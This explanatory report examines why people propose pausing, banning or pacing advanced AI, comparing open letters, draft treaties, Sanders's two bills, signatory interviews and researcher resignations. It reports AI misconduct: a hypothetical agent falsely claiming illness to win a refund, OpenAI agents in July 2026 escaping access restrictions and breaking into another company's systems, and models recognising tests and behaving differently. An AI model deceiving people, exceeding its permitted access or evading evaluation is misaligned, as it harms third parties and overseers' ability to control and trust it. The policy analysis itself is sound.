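# What motivates proposals to pause advanced AI development

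## What is a pause proposal, and what would make one motive central?

A pause proposal is a call to stop some defined part of building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems for a limited time. Scientists, campaigners and legislators have made such proposals since 2023, and in 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies also began to talk about slowing down. Some of these people expect AI that nobody can correct or switch off. Others worry about terrorists with better tools, a few companies with too much power, or mass unemployment. These differences matter because a legislator who fears unemployment might accept a generous welfare programme in place of a pause, while one who fears uncontrollable machines would not.

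### Pause, ban and pacing

The best-known proposal for a pause, or moratorium, is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and it takes enormous computing power. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

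A ban either has no end date or lasts until some demanding condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A requirement like this, which must be met before the stopped work may resume, is a lifting condition. Whether a proposal is a pause or a ban depends heavily on its lifting condition, since a "pause" with a condition that nobody can meet is effectively a ban.

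Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Calls for pacing usually come with calls for coordination, because no lab wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the game theory puzzle in which two parties end up worse off because neither can trust the other to hold back.

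Proposers often combine these measures. In the essay *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), US senator Bernie Sanders asked for both an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### The main calls, March 2023 to November 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 31,000 people have signed it.
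- May 2023: In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, AI experts and public figures ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute launched its statement on superintelligence, for which it has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.
- November 2025: A draft treaty for a halt appeared under the title *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).
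- March 2026: Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres. In the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, they cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined.
- 28 July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.
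- 3 September 2026: Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that combines a pause with a ban, in the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.
- 4 September 2026: The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).
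- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.
- 23 September 2026: The campaigner Andrea Miotti called for a prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).
- 24 September 2026: Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed calls for pacing from heads of government, but asked for practical measures, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026).
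- 18 November 2026: The technology investor Geoff Ralston pleaded with everyone building frontier AI to stop, in *Stop!* (2026).

The company leaders joined these calls late and endorsed pacing, the mildest of the three measures. Even pacing may be difficult to carry out, according to the full headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### Frontier models, agents and superintelligence

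A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is far from one now.

The effects a model can have on the world depend a good deal on how people set it up. Suppose Lena's plans change after she books a non-refundable hotel room, and she asks a chatbot how she might get her money back. The model replies with suggestions and a draft letter. Lena decides which of them to use, and nothing happens until she sends something.

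Now suppose Lena gives the same model access to her email and web browser and types, "Get my money back." The model finds the booking in her inbox and fills in the hotel's refund form. The hotel refuses. The model then finds a clause in the terms and conditions that lets guests who fall ill claim a refund, and files a claim that she is ill.

In the second case the model is working as an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Lena used the same model but gave it tools and a task. Its autonomy is the degree to which it chooses and carries out its own steps without her direction or approval. Its goal-pursuit consists in selecting actions because they lead to the refund, and trying another route when the hotel blocks the obvious one. Autonomy and goal-pursuit can vary separately. If Lena insisted on approving every message, the model would have much less autonomy,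 but it would still look for a way round the refusal.

The false claim is a small case of misalignment. An AI system is aligned when what it aims at matches what its developers or users intend, and Lena intended to seek a refund honestly. If she had asked for the lie, the model would have been aligned with her, and the hotel would have been the victim of misuse. Alignment therefore depends on whose intentions count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) allows for the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

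Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is roughly the Future of Life Institute's definition. Sanders and Casar's definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is wider. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first part arguably covers some models already in use, so two supporters of "a ban on superintelligence" may want to ban quite different things.

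### Four families of concern

The reasons people give for a pause fall into four groups. The table lists them alongside the risk categories of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also advised on the 2023 pause letter, but the report makes no policy recommendations.

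| Concern | What goes wrong | Where Bengio and colleagues place it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems | Malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability |
| Misuse | People do harm on purpose with an AI system that does what they ask | Malicious use: crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Concentration of power | A small group gains lasting economic, political or military dominance through control of AI | No category of its own |
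| Economic disruption | AI takes over work faster than people can find other jobs or income | Systemic risks, as labour market impacts |

The two schemes differ because they serve different purposes. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about, so an AI that escapes all human control falls under the same heading as a chatbot that invents a legal precedent. The difference between these risks matters to someone weighing a pause, since no one proposes halting an industry over invented precedents alone. Their evidence also stops in December 2025, so their judgement that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control predates the incidents of 2026.

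The review also has a section on "risks to human autonomy", meaning risks to people's capacity to form their own beliefs and act on them. Part of that section is close to the topic of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. Bengio and colleagues call this "passive" loss of control because it doesn't require a machine to resist anyone. Gradual disempowerment falls between loss of control and economic disruption, but its mechanism is closer to that of economic disruption because AI replaces people.

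In three of the families, the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants, whether that user is a terrorist, a would-be autocrat or an employer cutting staff. In the fourth, loss of control, misalignment usually causes the damage, although someone could also instruct an AI system to escape control. Amodei's warnings touch all four. Quartz summarised the dangers in his January 2026 essay as bioterror, autocracy, labour upheaval and further concentration of wealth, and Sanders quotes him from the same month on AI systems that are "unpredictable and difficult to control". Present harms such as discrimination and environmental damage fit none of the families well. The Future of Life Institute called them deeply concerning in 2023 but did not base its call for a pause on them.

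People who share a concern can also favour different remedies. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone may download. Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development* that they warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few providers and called for more openness. Sanders supports a pause because of the same worry about power that led these companies to oppose restrictions.

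### Three senses of "central"

A motive can be central because proposers state it most often, because most supporters hold it, or because the case for a pause would fail without it. Proposers' texts show how often they state a motive, but learning what supporters believe requires surveys. Whether the case would fail without a motive depends on how the argument is structured, so counting statements or supporters can't settle it.

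A motive can be central in one of these senses and not another, partly because of how open letters are written and signed. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 letter with a few outside experts; the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign, and not all of them agreed with every line. "Pacing the Frontier" is deliberately vaguer. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised its drafters for not spelling out the full threat, which let people sign without endorsing a particular view of it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to this vagueness because readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, while signatories might mean the replacement of humanity. Wording this vague is weak evidence of what the signatories fear.

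A motive is central in the sense of being indispensable when the proposer would no longer want a pause if that concern were solved.

Suppose a member of parliament, Ana Ruiz, proposes a two-year pause on training frontier models. In her speech she spends ten minutes on job losses, three on terrorists misusing AI, two on loss of control and one on the power of technology companies. A poll finds that most of her supporters are chiefly afraid of terrorism. So job loss is the motive she states most, and misuse is the one her supporters most widely hold. An interviewer then asks whether she would withdraw the bill if any one of these problems were solved. She says she would still want the pause if every displaced worker had a secure income, and likewise if no terrorist could get anything useful out of a model or if the companies' power were no longer a problem. But she would withdraw the bill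 if engineers could show that any model, however capable, would always accept correction and shutdown, and she would then deal with jobs through taxes and with terrorism through policing. Her case for a pause therefore depends on her concern about loss of control, although she spent only two minutes on it.

The test misleads when someone has two reasons that would each be enough. If Ana thought that terrorism alone justified a pause, and that loss of control alone did too, she would answer "no" every time, and it would look as though none of her concerns mattered. The remedy is to ask instead whether she would still want the pause if a given concern were her only one. Solving one problem may also make another worse. An AI that always obeys is more useful to a would-be dictator, so a person who stopped worrying about loss of control might have more reason to worry about concentration of power.

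Some proposers have come close to stating in writing which motive is central to their case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a halt as "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover" and as the only acceptable way to deal with them. For mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, it describes a halt only as "an effective tool". Without the concern about misalignment, a halt would still be useful, but the paper would lose its argument that nothing else will do. The paper also allows that other people may support a halt for those other reasons, so most supporters' motive could differ from the one its case depends on.

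### Motives and triggers

A motive is a reason for wanting a pause, while a trigger is the event that leads someone to propose one at a particular time. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI got round the restrictions on their internet access and broke into another company's systems. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared about a week after the news, and Sanders opens the September essay with messages those agents had sent one another. The incident helps explain the timing and the opening lines, but it explains less about the motive, since Sanders had already announced the data-centre moratorium in March and supports the argument about control partly with Amodei's remark from January. Miotti similarly urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot", implying that the reason for a prohibition already existed.

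An event can affect more than when a proposal is made. Before the break-in, thezvi would have called it premature to force the labs to slow down. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and repair severe misalignment problems. He had worried about loss of control all along, but the break-in changed his view of how soon someone would have to act on it.

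## What reasons do the proposals themselves give?

Most proposals to pause advanced AI development list the harms they are meant to prevent, usually near the top. These are the reasons the drafters chose to give in public. A proposal also has to specify what must stop and when it may start again, and those terms come further down.

### What the campaigners ask for

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, automate away every job, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of their civilisation. It added that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions.

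The six months were meant specifically for AI labs and independent experts to write shared safety protocols for the design of advanced AI, under outside audit, so that any system that followed them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute listed remedies for propaganda and unemployment separately, as work to do "in parallel", and did not make training wait for them. These included watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, and institutions able to cope with economic disruption. The pause also left GPT-4, which could already write propaganda, on the market. For someone who feared only propaganda, the pause would have done little more than delay models that could write it better.

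The institute said it wanted to step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". These are models whose makers cannot see why they produce a given output or foresee what the next version will be able to do. The letter's footnote on "profound risks" has a similar focus. Of the twelve works it lists, nine deal with alignment, control or existential risk and one with the labour market. A footnote is weak evidence of motive, but it suggests which literature the drafters consulted.

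A fixed pause leaves open what should happen if the protocols aren't ready in time. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQs that the wider reforms would take longer than six months. It mainly hoped that the companies racing to develop AI would use the time to coordinate.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, keeps GPT-4 as the threshold but would end the pause when certain conditions are met rather than after a fixed period. It wants a worldwide pause on training general AI systems that exceed any of three limits: a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt. Training of the general systems could resume once people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

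PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems, which would turn the pause into a ban. It also says that even safe, controllable AI should go ahead only under strong democratic control, because a superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country. Concentration of power is therefore a separate reason for PauseAI to object, and would remain one even if alignment were solved.

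The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, whereas its earlier proposal targeted the next generation of models. The statement is a single sentence containing only the demand and two conditions for lifting the prohibition. A separate note headed "Context" lists the harms, which range from economic obsolescence and disempowerment, through lost freedoms, dignity and control, to national security risks and human extinction.

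The draft treaty of November 2025 came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Aaron Scher, one of its researchers, gave a talk on the plan three months earlier, while the work was still in progress. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) outlines a treaty that would set up an international body to monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict research. Scher argues that people need time to learn how to develop AI safely, and he models the plan on historical arms control agreements. The published draft would likewise allow development to continue once it no longer carried the risks that prompted the halt.

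ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti leads, asks for a ban on superintelligence. Miotti wants governments to act "while we still can", which makes most sense if he expects a point after which they could no longer stop the technology. Governments could still pass laws about unemployment or propaganda after the harm began, so his concern seems closer to a fear of losing control, though a dictatorship that nobody could remove would also fit.

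Senator Sanders's two measures are bills rather than appeals. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is the official text of his March bill. The sources for the September bill are the sponsors' own summary and press reports of the version they unveiled three weeks later, including Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

| Proposal | What would stop | Until when | Stated harms |
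|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months, for work on shared safety protocols | Propaganda, job loss, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Training of general AI systems above GPT-4's level | People can build them safely and keep them under democratic control; possibly never | Unsafe superintelligence, control of it by one company or country, inequality |
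| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in | Economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms and dignity, loss of control, national security risks, extinction |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, November 2025 | Large-scale training and some AI research | Development no longer carries the stated risks | Misalignment and AI takeover above all; also misuse, instability, mass unemployment |
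| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Construction and upgrading of AI data centres | New laws on product safety, jobs, shared wealth, electricity bills, climate and more | Mostly job loss; also surveillance, extinction, electricity use |
| Superintelligence bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, for good; advanced AI development, for a time | No end to the ban; the pause lasts until a new regulator has set safety rules | Loss of control, catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, danger to democracy and finance |
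| ControlAI (Miotti), September 2026 | Superintelligence | A prohibition, to begin now | A disaster of which recent incidents were warnings |

The fourth column has many more entries than the third, and they are more varied. Every proposal that sets a purpose or a condition for its halt includes safety in some form. PauseAI and the 2025 statement also include consent from voters or the public. Four of the other proposals mention economic harm, but only the data-centre bill would delay anything until Congress had dealt with jobs, wealth or electricity bills.

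### Why the clauses count for more than the preamble

Drafters can easily add a harm to a preamble because doing so forbids nothing. Nobody has to change their plans, and a reader who thinks the harm is exaggerated can still sign. Scope is harder to settle. Each activity that a drafter forbids brings new opponents, and leaving one out means tolerating its harm for now. Setting a condition for lifting the pause is also difficult, since it commits the drafter to let the work go on once the condition is met.

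Removing "national security risks" from the 2025 statement's context note would not change which systems the prohibition covers or how long it lasts. But if the condition for lifting the prohibition did not include "controllably", scientists could end it for a system that looked harmless but that nobody could switch off. If the condition did not include "strong public buy-in", they could end it without public support.

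If scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and would obey its operators, the prohibition's scientific condition would be met, even if economists agreed that it would take nearly every job. The prohibition would then stay in force only if the public refused its consent, which it might well do because of the job losses. A drafter mainly concerned about jobs would hardly have left their protection to depend on public opinion.

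Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who signed the 2025 statement, agree on its safety condition but describe what it requires a little differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which quotes several signatories, reports that Bengio wants systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". On his reading, "safely" covers misuse too. Russell said the proposal was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, but a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction.

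A proposal's scope is imperfect evidence of motive because drafters choose limits that inspectors can measure. PauseAI sets limits on parameters and computing power partly because a few firms make the necessary chips and governments could track the chips. The number of parameters is not itself what people fear. Data centres are also a convenient target because they are hard to hide. This problem affects the conditions for lifting a pause less, since a drafter can demand "democratic control" without knowing how to measure it, so the two kinds of clause are best read together.

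In its longer-term proposals, PauseAI expects the cost of training to keep falling, until someone could perhaps build a superintelligence on consumer hardware. It would therefore consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving chips. PauseAI's main condition is that people know how to build such systems safely. Until they do, a well-meaning hobbyist would be dangerous too, so the reason for these limits is not just a fear of terrorists with cheap models.

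The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal is the clearest example of one whose scope shows its motive. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that conscious systems might suffer in ways their makers would not recognise, and that people could copy such systems in enormous numbers. His moratorium would cover a weak, obedient system that might feel pain, but not a powerful system without consciousness, even if it caused mass unemployment. Research on consciousness could justify lifting the moratorium before 2050 or extending it afterwards. None of the proposals in the table mentions suffering in machines, and a pause that ends once AI is safe for humans would not address it.

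### Two bills from one senator

Congress has passed neither bill. The data-centre bill, S. 4214, went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It was still there in August, with Sanders as its only Senate sponsor, according to *US SB4214* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan. The superintelligence bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

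The two bills would stop quite different things. Under S. 4214, a site is an AI data centre if it is used to develop or run AI models at scale, whatever its power capacity. A site used for anything else also counts if its power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either liquid cooling or equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Existing centres could keep operating, so a lab could train a far stronger model in data centres it already owns. The moratorium would prevent a company from building a new centre even for a harmless translation service.

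This moratorium's effect on AI capabilities is therefore closer to pacing than to a pause. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders described it in the same announcement as both a "reasonable pause" and a way to slow AI down until democracy catches up.

The superintelligence bill applies to systems based on what they can do, wherever they run. Its sponsors have described the threshold in different ways. On 3 September the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders wrote of systems that "surpass human intelligence", while the summary by Sanders and Casar referred to systems that "match or exceed" human performance. Both reports of 23 September use "exceeds". If the final text does too, the sponsors have dropped the wider version. The narrower one would fit better with the fear that people could no longer supervise such systems than with concern about jobs, since a system that only matches people across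 most tasks is enough to replace them at work.

The other half of the definition, on the capacity to disempower humanity, has changed less. The September summary gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Deception and self-modification are worries about control, but help with weapons is mostly a worry about misuse, so even this bill covers some misuse.

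The lifting conditions differ more sharply still. Under S. 4214, building may resume only after Congress has passed one or more laws to ensure:

- federal review and approval of AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity";
- policies to prevent job displacement;
- a share for the American people in the wealth that AI companies generate;
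- no increase in consumers' electricity bills from new data centres;
- no worsening of climate change and no harm to the environment from them;
- a right for affected communities to approve or reject them;
- no government subsidies for them;
- union jobs with strong labour standards.

One of these laws must also expressly end the moratorium. Loss of control could be covered only by the phrase "the future of humanity" in the first requirement.

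The pause in the superintelligence bill would last until a new federal department was running and had set rules and procedures for reviewing models, while the ban would be permanent. Neither depends on jobs, shared wealth or electricity.

The timing of the safety checks has also changed. S. 4214 would require approval before a product's release. The superintelligence bill would require developers to submit plans before they start and the department to monitor frontier systems at every stage. Review at release can protect customers from a bad product, but it would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents in July. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that those agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, before any question of release arose.

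The inspections each proposal calls for also indicate its motives. S. 4214 would have the Secretary of Energy report every quarter on each data centre's finances, water and energy use, emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages and jobs, among other things. Nothing on the list concerns what the models inside can do. The agency in the September summary would look for abilities such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and would supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

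S. 4214 would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. Since "comparable" refers to the whole list of requirements, a country with excellent AI safety rules but no protection against job displacement would apparently not qualify. The superintelligence bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere. To enforce its rules, S. 4214 would let the Secretary issue subpoenas, conduct inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. The superintelligence bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

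Even if engineers found a way to make every AI system accept correction and shutdown, the moratorium in S. 4214 would continue, because the laws on jobs, wealth and electricity would still be missing. It would also continue if Congress had passed those laws but had no system for approving products. The moratorium would end only when every condition was met, so no single condition can be identified as the one on which the case for it depends.

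The superintelligence bill would still apply after the same breakthrough, because its definition, as reported, has no exception for a superintelligence that obeys. Yet its sponsors' arguments are almost all about control. Sanders asked in the Associated Press interview whether people really want a machine that could "act independently of human control", and Casar called for a ban on AI "too powerful to control". Perhaps the drafters assume that an obedient superintelligence is impossible, so an exception would be pointless. Or they may object to the obedient kind too, since it would belong to somebody. Sanders's remark that humanity's future must not rest with "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" is at least consistent with the second explanation.

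Sanders probably holds both concerns, about workers and about runaway machines, and wrote a bill for each. He had already warned of an AI that "destroys the planet" in his March announcement, and he did not present the new bill as a replacement for the old one. The dates would also fit a shift in concern from workers to runaway machines, since OpenAI's July incident came between the March and September announcements and features in the second. If he does hold both concerns, the clauses are good evidence of what each bill is for, but weaker evidence of which concern matters more to him.

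### Are the lists only there to win allies?

A sceptic can object that long lists of harms are meant to attract signatories. A drafter who wants trade unionists, generals and parents to sign includes a harm that concerns each group, so the list is little evidence of why the drafter wanted a pause.

In the context note to the 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute says its aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that others know it, so the number and variety of signatories matter more for this purpose than their reasons. Hardin lists Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the Duke of Sussex among the first signatories. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore objected to autonomous machines that nobody knows how to control, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected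 to AI that grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising.

The Future of Life Institute had done something similar in 2023, in an FAQ for readers who thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals the best humans at almost any task, was mere hype. It told them "That's OK" and offered reasons to support the pause that did not depend on believing in uncontrollable machines. These reasons involved misuse, including malicious users, misled consumers, and a drug-discovery model that researchers had shown could design biochemical weapons.

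PauseAI openly recommends a ban on training AI on copyrighted material because it would help with copyright, slow the growth of inequality and slow progress towards superintelligence. An illustrator concerned about copyright and someone who expects human extinction could both support the ban. PauseAI lists it under measures that "effectively slow down" AI, so slowing AI is probably its own priority.

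If the lists are for recruiting, we would expect them to change with the audience while the demands stay much the same. The institute's two texts fit that fairly well. The 2025 text omits propaganda, the subject of the 2023 text's opening question, and adds civil liberties, dignity and national security. The target also changed, from models beyond GPT-4 to superintelligence. But the standard for going ahead hardly changed. The 2023 text required systems to be safe beyond reasonable doubt, and the 2025 text required a scientific consensus on safety and control. The objection is largely right about these two texts, and their preambles are weak evidence of the institute's own motive.

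Later documents also repeat a proposal's preamble more readily than its conditions. Sanders's findings in S. 4214 quote all four questions from the 2023 letter, then skip with an ellipsis to the demand for a six-month pause. The omitted passage includes the institute's standard that developers should build powerful AI only when they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable.

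Sanders's bill is harder for a sceptic to dismiss, because the harms it lists reappear in its conditions for lifting the pause. Its first finding lists ten warnings, predictions and plans from prominent people. Six concern machines taking over work, including Jim Farley of Ford on the loss of half of white-collar jobs and Jeff Bezos's reported plan to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. One is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction. The conditions for lifting the pause have a similar emphasis, with much about workers and only a few words about humanity's future.

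The sceptic may reply that conditions can also attract supporters. A clause on union jobs pleases unions, and a local veto pleases towns that don't want a data centre nearby. When Sanders announced the bill, his office counted more than 100 communities that had already adopted their own moratoriums. Axios notes that Sanders and Bannon, who agree on little else, have united against data centres. The conditions are also less binding than they seem, since a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

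That is true, but gaining these allies also has drawbacks. Someone who wants strict safety rules but has no interest in union contracts or electricity tariffs has good reason not to support S. 4214. If Congress passed only a product-safety law, Sanders would have to keep fighting for the moratorium or explain why the other seven requirements no longer mattered. The Future of Life Institute doesn't have this problem with civil liberties, because it can mention them in a context note and never raise them again.

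## What worries the people who support a pause?

Someone who signs an open letter endorses its demand, but may not share its writers' reasons. In spring 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked some of the first people to sign the pause letter what had worried them. Since then, pollsters have asked the American public related questions, and several AI researchers have explained why they left their jobs.

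### The first signatories of the 2023 letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 signatories and described the answers in *Why They're Worried*. They wrote to the first hundred whose addresses were public, and to nearly every early signatory with ties to MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 of them in interviews. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

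Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and some barely agreed with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the institute had asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, but he expected the letter to affect the public. Others wanted to push regulators to act. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

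A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Many worried about what AI systems were already doing or would soon do: spreading convincing falsehoods, manipulating voters, leading lonely people to become attached to chatbots, and eroding trust in what people read. They also worried about what Struckman and Kupiec call bad actors. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand feared fraudsters who clone voices to fake kidnappings and people who might use AI to produce lethal chemicals. Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried about AI as a weapon of war.

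Interviewees also worried about slower social effects. Most brought up job losses, many were troubled by the power of a few companies, and very few mentioned the environment. Several objected to what Struckman and Kupiec call AI colonialism, meaning the use of badly paid workers in poorer countries to label data and moderate content, and the worldwide spread of a few developers' values.

Only a few supporters of a pause worried most about extinction. One was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a one per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

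All the signatories who took part thought AI development was moving too fast. Struckman and Kupiec trace nearly all the signatories' worries to companies releasing systems that even their makers could not explain or reliably predict. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called this "just bad engineering". Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), pointed out that civil engineers do not build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it out.

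The argument that AI could escape human control also starts from the premise that nobody knows why a system does what it does. Such a system may invent a legal precedent today, and a much stronger successor may do something far worse. Most of these signatories accepted that premise and applied it to nearer harms. MIT News quotes *Wired*'s verdict on the study, that relatively few signatories feared "a looming threat to humanity". That is accurate, but it doesn't show that the rest ruled out such a threat. Vardi, for one, declined to say whether doomsday was coming, and said that people had to deal with the "clear and present danger" now.

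The study is small, with only 37 of the 143 people taking part. Signatories who felt misrepresented by the letter had more reason to reply than those who agreed with it, so the sample may exaggerate the disagreement. Struckman and Kupiec also oversampled MIT, and they rank the worries with words like "most" and "several" instead of counting how many people named each one. Everyone answered when GPT-4 was the newest model. The study is good evidence that early signatories had many different motives, but weak evidence of how common each motive was, and even weaker evidence of what the same people would say in 2026.

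### The researchers who resigned

Jacob Coxon's reasons were much closer to the fears in the letter. He worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where he resigned on 8 September 2026. He explained why in a post on X, which the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reprinted. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and he expected AI systems to soon be able to hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". He also said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he did not mention unemployment or terrorists.

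Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his breaking point was the pressure to win combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor. He said models now recognise when someone is testing them and reason about it. This makes tests less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he resigned because he feared that a company under pressure to race would do so later.

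He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that money suggests he was sincere, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. A pause was not his first choice. He thought agreements between US labs to pace development had become more realistic, and that preventing a global race "may require" a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Some of his colleagues shared his fear. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees were more concerned. Both men chose to work on alignment, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. But unlike most of the 2023 signatories,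 they see the newest models before almost anyone else.

Other researchers have left for less specific reasons. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon with Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 because "safety culture and processes" had come second to "shiny products". Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". According to Gizmodo, he explained the peril in a footnote as a "poly-crisis" underpinned by a "meta-crisis".

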